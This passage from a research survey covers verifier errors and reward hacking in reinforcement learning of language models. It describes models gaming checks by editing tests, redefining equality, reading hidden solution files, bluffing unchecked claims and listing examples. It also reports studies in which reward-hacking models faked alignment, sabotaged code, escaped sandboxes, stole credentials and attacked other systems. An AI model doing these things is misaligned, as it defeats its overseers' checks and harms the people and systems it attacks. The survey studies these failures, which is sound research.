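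The validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish a general threshold. Part of the improvement may have come from formatting, because the penalty for leaving out the code block stayed accurate throughout.

Inverting a whole group's results is a fairly mild kind of noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so with an inversion rate of 30%, the average update is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the noise-free one and still goes in the right direction. Errors made separately on each response can distort the comparisons within a group. Suppose one response in a group of eight is correct and the verifier misjudges each response 10% of the time. On average, it will accept 0.7 wrong responses and 0.9 correct ones per group. In the experiments, 10% noise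 lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891 when it inverted whole groups and to 0.864 when it affected each response separately, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

Models also differ in how much verifier error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that inverted the rewards for a share of the questions. With 40% inverted, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where d is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning, so training can fail even when d is above zero.

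Random errors are also easier to correct for, because their rates describe them fully. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the false-positive and false-negative rates separately and adjusts training for them in two ways. Both corrections improved reasoning under artificial noise and with real verifiers.

### Persistent errors

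Many real verifiers make the same mistake every time. If a test suite doesn't try an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists will pass in every round of training. Such a persistent false positive pushes the policy towards the same wrong response each time the policy writes it, so the pushes add up, whereas those from random errors tend to cancel out.

Egashira and colleagues added persistent errors to an otherwise exact verifier. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the exact verifier. Random errors and the rejection of correct answers in a common mathematical format both delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

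Persistent false positives did more damage. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the correct one, by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, which left little difference within each group to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with the exact verifier.

Another verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact verifier. With "Certainly", the model learned to open with the word and then usually did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and invented the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

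To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages that an exact verifier would have given the responses containing the trigger. A positive average means that these responses are correct more often than others in their groups. They repeated the experiment with various three-token phrases as triggers. When a phrase was common before training, accuracy tended to collapse if the average was negative and usually plateaued if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative average tended to disappear, because the policy seldom wrote them and the rewards for correct answers made them less likely.

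The same trigger could therefore affect two models differently. In the random-reward experiments by Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct more often when it wrote Python. A verifier that accepted "python" might harm that model less, though nobody appears to have tested this.

A verifier's initial error rate can also be misleading. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted them only above the correct answer, or only below it. It then made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo, probably because one-sided errors push a model consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

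Using d as a guide has the same weakness, because the false-alarm rate can rise during training. These experiments used simple sums, small models and errors designed by the researchers, so they show what persistent errors can do but don't measure how often real errors have those effects.

### Errors in deployed tests

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which a model must fix bugs in real software. Tests check each proposed change, or patch. Rajan (2026) audited these tests with an automated attacker that looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed.

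Gupta and Joshi report that the attacker succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 18.4% with a single attempt. In R2E-Gym, another collection of coding tasks, it succeeded on at least 25%. These figures measure how many tasks have a gap that a search can find. A model that isn't looking for gaps may submit such patches much less often, although some models exploit tests deliberately.

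Tests for code can also reject correct work. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. This rate isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because one would expect to find such tests among the problems that models often fail. But the 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems have such tests.

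Fixing one kind of error can introduce the other. In Rajan's audit, language models wrote new tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution. A developer who added them without checking would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

### A preregistered experiment

Audits of this kind measure the tests but not their effect on a model that trains on them. Zhang studied that effect in a training experiment, using errors already present in the MBPP tests. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main measures and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

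The experiment had two arms. In one, a program earned a reward if it passed the original MBPP tests. In the other, it had to pass the much larger set of tests from the extended version. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, the settings and the amount of compute. In each arm, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, for 400 steps of GRPO, once with each of five random seeds. Zhang then compared the models on 292 tasks held out from training, scoring them all with the larger test suites.

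The larger suite replaced the original tests instead of adding to them, and on 313 of 378 MBPP tasks the two suites have no tests in common. The larger suite also contains mistakes, so a program that passes the original tests but fails the larger suite isn't necessarily wrong.

Training with the original tests rewarded such programs throughout. They made up 14.5% of accepted responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no detectable upward trend. Zhang's paper also gives an overall figure of 8.82% for what it describes as the same share, so the size of the share is less certain than the absence of an upward trend.

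Zhang then examined all 2,821 of these programs and classed 47.57% as actually wrong, so about half of the suspect rewards went to programs with real bugs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. This part of the study was exploratory, and the estimate fell from 68.84% as Zhang added rules for excusing programs that weren't at fault.

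These rewards had little measurable effect on ability. The model trained with the larger suite scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on the held-out tasks than the model trained with the original tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. This was well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable difference. Both models also outperformed the untrained model, so the small gap doesn't mean that both failed to learn. The original tests did inflate the training reward, which was 8.37 points higher than with the larger suite.

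Zhang argues that training kept rewarding mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. The tasks where this happened most were largely the ones that produced accepted errors during training (rank correlation 0.80). Of the 11 recurring kinds of wrong output Zhang examined, 9 were at least as common among the untrained model's accepted errors as among the trained model's.

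The comparison within groups may help explain why the share didn't grow. Correct programs and accepted errors in the same group get equal advantages, so all the positive advantage goes to wrong code only when every accepted program in the group is wrong. This happened in about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed.

In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, the word "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, so a single habit was enough to pass. A gap in the tests for one MBPP task, however, usually rewards a mistake specific to that task, which gives the policy less to carry over to other tasks. This is an inference from comparing the two studies, which used different tasks and models.

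Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families. Real bugs made up 45.37% of the suspect programs for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for the Llama model. The share of suspect programs among accepted responses declined slightly for DeepSeek and stayed flat for Llama. It also did not grow in further runs of 800 steps, with three seeds per model. This evidence is stronger for the DeepSeek model, because the experiment would have missed a four-point rise in the Llama model about 63% of the time.

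A small average difference could hide more harm on particular tasks. On held-out tasks where the original tests had known gaps, the Qwen model trained with those tests scored 1.60 points lower, but the DeepSeek model trained with them scored 1.39 points higher. Zhang treats the Qwen result as an association, not as evidence of cause.

Zhang limits the conclusions to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programming tasks and runs of this length. With five seeds, the experiment couldn't reliably detect true gaps of about 0.2 to 1.5 points, and the longer runs reused the same 250 training tasks. Results might also differ for stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones.

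## How models game checks made by programs

In Zhang's experiment, the tests mostly rewarded mistakes that the model was already making. A model can also write a response that passes because of how the check works. It can do this in at least four ways:

| Route | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying the letter of the check | Meets every condition that the program tests, but leaves out what the task asked for | Asked for a rule that separates two kinds of train, it lists the trains of each kind |
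| Interfering with the check | Changes the tests, the scoring code or something they rely on | Asked to repair a program, it edits the test that fails |
| Obtaining the answer | Finds a result that it was supposed to work out | Asked to solve a word puzzle, it opens a file that contains the word |
| Making claims the check does not cover | Asserts something that earns reward although the program hasn't tested it | Asked whether a program has a bug, it answers "correct" without looking for one |

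### Telling gaming from mistakes and memorization

The reward does not show whether the model solved the task, gamed the tests or made a mistake that the tests missed. Suppose a function should return the number of days in a given month, and the tests never try a leap year. A program that leaves out leap years will pass, even though the model made an honest mistake. The model is gaming the tests if it instead writes a program that stores their inputs and returns the expected value for each one. With different tests, the model would probably have made the same mistake about leap years, but the stored list would have been different.

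Memorization is a separate problem. A model may reproduce a working calendar function from its training data. The verifier should accept the function because it is correct, but the response is poor evidence that the model can solve new problems. Changing the problem, for example by asking about an invented calendar, would show whether the model can do more than recall the function.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by violating its instructions. The tasks come from SWE-bench, which contains real software bugs, and LiveCodeBench, which contains short algorithmic problems. A language model altered the tests so that they contradicted the written description of the task.

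In one version, the altered test requires a single wrong value, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the other, a new test contradicts an existing one, so the same call has to return both 4 and 5. No program that always gives the same output for the same input can pass both tests, whether it is correct, mistaken or memorized. In the first version, a mistaken program could in principle pass, but only if its mistake produced exactly the required wrong value and didn't affect the other tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues also removed altered tests that the original repair or an unchanged program could pass.

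A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is gaming a check. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model whose reasoning during training included a plan to return success for one particular input and ended with "Let's hack." OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. That isn't gaming in itself, since a model can think about the grader and still do the task. A model can also exploit a check without writing down a plan.

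Reading the whole record of an attempt doesn't always reveal cheating. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks.

### Listing the trains

One of the clearest examples of models passing a check without doing the intended task comes from a logic puzzle. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for the shortest logical rule that explains the difference. In a simplified case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule would be "a train goes east if it has a red car".

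In one kind of puzzle, a model sees trains labeled east or west and must write a rule that explains the labels. A model can write the same rule in many ways, so comparing its answer with a key would reject correct answers. The usual check applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether each one gets the right direction. A model can pass by writing "train0 goes east; train1 goes west", which repeats the examples without explaining why the trains differ or where a new train would go.

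Helff and colleagues expose such answers by renaming the objects. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars get new names too, but the colours and other properties stay the same. They then apply the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle, without asking the model again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses train names that no longer exist. An answer that passes the ordinary check and fails after renaming counts as a shortcut. A memorized rule would pass both checks, so renaming detects only answers that depend on the names.

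Some shortcuts were plainly lists. Others were lists worded as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1, or …", with more cars identified by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the model to conceal what it was doing. The output alone can't establish that, because the model may have worded the list as a rule just to follow the requested format.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini can spend more or less effort reasoning before it answers, and its shortcuts increased with effort:

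| Reasoning effort | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 550 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | about 680 | 32 | about 5% |
| High | about 795 | 84 | about 10% |

The first and last columns are calculated from the published accuracies. (The shortcuts at high effort add up to 83 across the four levels of difficulty.) Extra reasoning therefore produced about 250 more real rules as well as 84 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues say that some of the extra effort may go into finding shortcuts. That is possible, but most of the additional accepted answers were real rules.

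About 70% of the shortcuts at high effort came from the hardest quarter of the puzzles. The smaller GPT-5-nano took shortcuts far more often. On the hardest 250 puzzles, it found a real rule only 3% of the time and took a shortcut on 184, so about 96% of its accepted answers there were shortcuts. The full GPT-5 took only four shortcuts across all 1,000 puzzles. These differences fit the idea that models give a list when they can't find the rule.

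Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which they classify as trained without it, took none. This comparison is limited evidence, because they presumed how OpenAI trained its models and because two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR than its 32-billion-parameter predecessor, took 13 shortcuts.

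Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps with the same settings, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the check with renamed objects. For the first copy, scores on both checks rose together until around step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. For the copy trained with renaming, the gap stayed close to zero.

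Correctness levelled off in this run but did not fall, so the run would not meet the stricter definitions of reward hacking. Still, the growing gap shows that the model was learning to exploit the check, which Zhang did not see with the MBPP tests. Listing the examples works on every puzzle, so the model only had to learn one habit, as with the planted errors in arithmetic. The experiment used one model and one kind of puzzle, with one run for each check.

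### Claims the program cannot test

A check may also reward part of an answer without testing it. If the answer is that a program has a bug, and it includes an input that triggers the bug, software can run the program to confirm it. If the answer is that the program is correct, a check based on tests will wrongly reward that answer whenever the program has a bug that the tests miss.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when training makes a model bluff, which means answering "correct" when a program has a bug. In one example, a function that should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1 and a step of 2, it returns 7 for the fifth term instead of 9. A model earns a reward r for reporting the bug with this input, or a reward b for answering "correct", an answer that nothing checks.

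Most of the experiments used logic puzzles in which the model has to say whether a result is *derivable*, meaning it follows from given facts and rules. Suppose p1 and p2 are facts, p1 and p2 together imply p3, and p3 implies p4. Then p4 is derivable. If the last rule is instead that p6 implies p4, and nothing implies p6, then p4 is not derivable. To support "not derivable", the model must list everything that does follow, and a program can check the list. In these puzzles, a program could also check every claim of "derivable" by requiring a proof. The researchers chose to give that claim a reward of b even without a valid proof, so that it would correspond to "correct" in the programming task.

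On a puzzle whose result is not derivable, bluffing pays b every time. An honest attempt pays r only when the supporting list is right, which happens with some probability p. Suppose a group of n responses contains k bluffs. In the version of GRPO used here, which does not divide by the standard deviation, the expected advantages are

bluff: ((n − k)/n)(b − pr); honest attempt: (k/n)(pr − b).

The update favours an honest attempt over a bluff when the attempt's average reward, pr, is greater than the bluff's reward, b. Here p is the model's success rate and r is the reward for a successful attempt. One of the models had a success rate of 0.77 before training. If b is 1 and r is 1.2, an honest attempt receives about 0.92 on average, so training favours the bluff even though a successful attempt receives more. For training to favour honesty in this model, r would have to be above about 1.30.

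This comparison, using the success rate before training, predicted the outcomes fairly well. Across seven combinations of task and starting model, runs with pr/b well below 1 generally ended with the model bluffing almost all the time, and no run above 1 did. When pr/b was just below 1, the result depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. In four runs at 0.95, honesty on puzzles with no derivation fell to 6–48%, then recovered to 68–85% because practice had raised the success rate of honest attempts.

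As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the starting success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but better attempts earned nothing extra, and all four of these runs collapsed into bluffing. The check's effect therefore depended on rewarding valid attempts in particular.

The simple comparison leaves out items on which the untested answer is true. Training on correct programs teaches the model to answer "correct", and this carries over to buggy ones. To include the effect, Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition for a small update to increase honesty:

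p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards items on which the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the pull from items where the untested answer is right. The derivation replaces the influence of each training item on each other item with an average. Because κ starts large and shrinks, a model may bluff more at first even if it ends up honest.

Rewarding bug reports too heavily creates the opposite error, in which models report bugs in correct programs. When pr/b was 3, training reduced the share of correct programs that two coding models judged correct, from 80% to 45% for one and from 74% to 52% for the other.

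Ten models that had collapsed into bluffing could still distinguish derivable puzzles from underivable ones internally, so their wrong answers were not simply honest mistakes. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which they fitted before reinforcement learning began. After the collapse, the same probe still ranked a derivable puzzle above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. However, the scores had shifted, so at its original cutoff the probe misclassified more than half of the underivable puzzles too.

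These models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results near the threshold are based on one or two runs. The experiments show what happens when models are deliberately rewarded for unchecked claims, but not how often developers set up such rewards by accident.

### Finding the answer

An agent that can search files or use the internet may find the answer it was supposed to work out. Unlike a memorized answer, this one is in the agent's environment, so removing the file that contains it prevents the agent from finding it there. The final answer may be correct, and a check that reads only that answer cannot detect how the agent got it.

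Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a simulated file system to a collection of text games. In 13 single-player games, they hid a file containing the solution, and software recorded any attempt to read it. Each of the 12 models tested played every game in five sessions of three rounds. On average, the models opened the file in 12.7% of sessions, but the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 and two others to 56.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

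Automatic recording avoids judging a model's motives but is less precise, because an agent that opened the file while looking around and then ignored its contents would still count as having hacked the game. Hacking rates depend heavily on the kind of opportunity. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file, but it exploited a planted bug in the game's code in 28% of sessions.

Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of three puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, in another experiment with five models. Most models exploited the files or bugs more often as the puzzles became harder, much as GPT-5-mini listed trains mainly on hard puzzles. When explicitly told not to hack, the models did so less often but didn't stop entirely. Threatening to replace them if they lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini models hacked less under such pressure.

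Models that kept a memory across ten games of Wordle often played several before opening the solution file, but once they had opened it, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive". A simpler explanation is that the models remembered where the file was and that opening it had worked.

### Interfering with the check

Some models change the check itself. On the impossible versions of SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found models editing the tests, even though the instructions forbade it. Others left the tests alone but redefined equality so that any comparison succeeded. Editing tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on tasks with contradictory tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including recognising particular tests and returning special values to pass them without altering the check.

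Blocking one method may lead an agent to try another. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team disabled certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

Two studies by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined what else a model learns when training rewards such behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to exploit tests, either in additional training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on programming environments that Anthropic had used in real training and knew to be exploitable, and the model learned to exploit them.

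It also misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. In evaluations, it cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' goals and tried to sabotage software it was working on. Further safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but not reliably when it worked as an agent.

When the training prompt presented exploiting the tests as acceptable, the model still learned to do it, but the habit no longer spread to the other kinds of misbehaviour. The verifier gave the same reward with either prompt, so the reward alone can't explain the spread. One explanation is that rewarding a model for something forbidden teaches it to break rules in general, and here the prompt had permitted the exploit.

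A separate study from October 2025 trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on tests. According to its summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the model did not learn to cheat when the training prompts included an instruction to cheat, perhaps because the instruction accounted for the behaviour.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) was the second and larger Anthropic study of training on exploitable environments. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 environments from real training that they knew were exploitable. They considered this a plausible stand-in for a training run with little effort to prevent reward hacking.

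In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, the resulting model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack but stopped for ethical reasons. The model concluded that the target appeared to be real, then went ahead with the attack. It was also willing to alter its own reward function, and it gave advice about biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

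The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or no reward to gain by misbehaving. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentary on the study, notes that the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but that Anthropic could get it to comply by saying its response would be graded and making the grader visible. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. The earlier model's misbehaviour had spread more widely. The two studies used different models, training and evaluations, so comparing them doesn't show which difference explains this.

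Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the simulations. The cause could have been the hacking or simply the large amount of additional reinforcement learning. According to a report by the Japanese news site ITmedia, *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), publicly released Claude models did not show comparable behaviour either. Those models had also gone through reinforcement learning, which makes the exploitable environments a more likely cause.

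Qi and colleagues modelled one simulation on a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In METR's interpretation, the agents apparently did this more to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal the answers. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Their simulations show that this kind of training can produce similar conduct, but they can't establish what led the agents in the real incident to act as they did.

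### How often it happens

Published cheating rates depend on what opportunities to cheat the researchers gave the model. On SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and o3 49%. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one altered test, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

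The models had no honest way to pass, so these figures measure how often they cheat when the alternative is to fail, not how often they would cheat on a task they could solve. Zhong and colleagues also let the models read and edit the tests and submit up to ten attempts. On average across the models, allowing repeated attempts raised cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%, and hiding the tests reduced it to almost zero.

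The wording of the instructions mattered even more. With contradictory tests on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts. It cheated 1% of the time under a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, and not to shape its code to pass them. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict prompt. The loosest prompt asked the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of what counted as cheating under it may have been a reasonable guess about which instruction took priority. The SWE-bench results don't have this ambiguity, because the main prompt there was strict.

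Allowing GPT-5 to stop and ask for human help also reduced its cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

Tests like these show what finished models do, but they are weaker evidence of how often training gives models a chance to hack rewards. Anthropic has released one figure on this from its own systems, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers. According to ITmedia's report on the post, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 to review them, and found problems in more than 10%. These included broken tasks and wrong settings as well as reward hacking, so the share with reward hacking may be lower. Two months earlier, Anthropic had discarded three days of Claude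 Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking.

Models trained against an exploitable check do not always learn to exploit it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberate weakness in their verifiers. Some weaknesses were trivial to exploit. One verifier, for example, accepted any program containing a certain comment. Every problem description included hints that made the weakness possible to find. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit these weaknesses very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for them. The researchers tried different settings, different mixtures of weaknesses and training with feedback from earlier attempts, but no run within their budget produced a high rate of exploitation.

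The small increase in measured hacks overstates the gaming. Any program that passed the weak verifier but failed a secure one counted as a hack, and many of these programs were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak verifier missed.

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it. Listing the trains is easy, and MacDiarmid and colleagues had told their model about exploits in advance. But the Qwen models had to discover an unfamiliar weakness while trying to solve a programming problem. This may explain the different results, although nobody has compared the set-ups directly.

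A second experiment by EleutherAI suggests that a model's inclination to exploit weaknesses matters as well as its ability. The researchers trained models by imitation on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 kinds. When told to look for weaknesses, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS's rate was still about 25%, while Qwen's fell below 5%.

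## How models game judges, rubrics and reward models

A program can match a number or run a test, but it can't check whether an answer to a medical question is accurate, clear and complete. Essays, summaries and advice are hard to grade for the same reason. People could grade the responses, but a training run may need millions of grades, so developers usually use a model instead. The grader may be a reward model or a language model prompted to grade, called a judge.

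These learned verifiers make a different kind of error from a test suite. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, each with a label showing which one a person preferred. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response i to response j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R_i − R_j)),

where R_i and R_j are the scores of the two responses. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as likely as possible.

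This procedure does not separate quality from features that accompany it. If people mostly preferred the longer response because it was more thorough, the reward model may learn to score length. It will predict preferences well as long as longer responses are more thorough, but a policy trained on its scores can make responses longer without making them more thorough.

Even a slight bias in a reward model can have a large effect. Suppose GRPO samples four equally good responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the reward model adds 0.01 for every 100 words. The rewards differ by at most 0.03, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Length would matter less if the responses also differed in quality. A policy can benefit from this bias without discovering a trick, because its responses already vary in length. The programming exploits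 that EleutherAI's Qwen models rarely learned were much harder to come across.

### Optimizing too far against a reward model

Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human labellers with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

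They then optimized a policy against a proxy using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two formulas fit the gold scores well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, so that d measures how far optimization has moved the policy. The gain in gold score is

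best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd); reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. In best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at d = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this corresponds to picking the best of about 147 responses. The gain would fall to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million responses. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

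Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

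The fall in the gold score also helps to show what kind of error is responsible. Suppose the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy scores would then select partly for noise, and each extra point of proxy score would bring an expected true gain of

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances were equal, the policy's true score would rise by half a point for each point of proxy score. The proxy would exaggerate the improvement, but the true score would never fall. Since it did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must behave differently or some other effect must be involved. Optimization may lead the policy to responses that the proxy consistently overrates, similar to the persistent errors that did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

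The gold model is also a reward model and probably has its own biases. If it shares a bias with the proxy, the experiment can't detect the resulting harm, so the decline could be worse when measured against what people actually want.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits them too, with GPT-4's preferences used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have worsened it.

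How far a policy can usefully move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the true gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality. The second term reflects the fact that the best of N independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N), and that M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses.

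More data therefore helps, but slowly. If p is 1, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million raises this ceiling by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a larger K risks optimizing errors in the proxy. They tested the square-root-logarithm pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The proof assumes that the quality of one response reveals nothing about the quality of another, whereas real reward models generalize between similar responses. It also gives only an upper limit on the gain and doesn't predict how much the true score falls when optimization goes too far.

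### Length, confidence and style

Developers have known about some of these biases for years and have tried to remove them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models to see how well this has worked. Four were recent and mostly near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

| Feature | Test | Result |
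|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 words, then with a wordier version of about 480 | The older model favoured the wordy version; several newer ones penalised it |
| Expressed uncertainty | Put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer | All five preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer with the hedge |
| Position | Move the correct option around a list | Every model favoured some positions, with deviations of 2% to 28% |
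| Style | Correlate the reward with how typical a response is of each of ten language models | Correlations of about 0.1 on average, and 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for some models |

The length result suggests that fixing biases one at a time can create new ones. The developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and they appear to have overcorrected. These reward models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one, so a policy trained against them might learn to be too brief.

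The bias against hedging is more worrying because it penalizes a model for honestly expressing uncertainty. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer dropped by 22.6% on average, so a policy could raise its reward by sounding certain.

These tests compare ready-made responses, so they show which features a policy could exploit but not how much it would exploit them. Fein and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems. Removing the part of the internal signal associated with length raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the length bias did little harm in that setting. However, training can exploit a bias much more than a single choice among 64 answers can.

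### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

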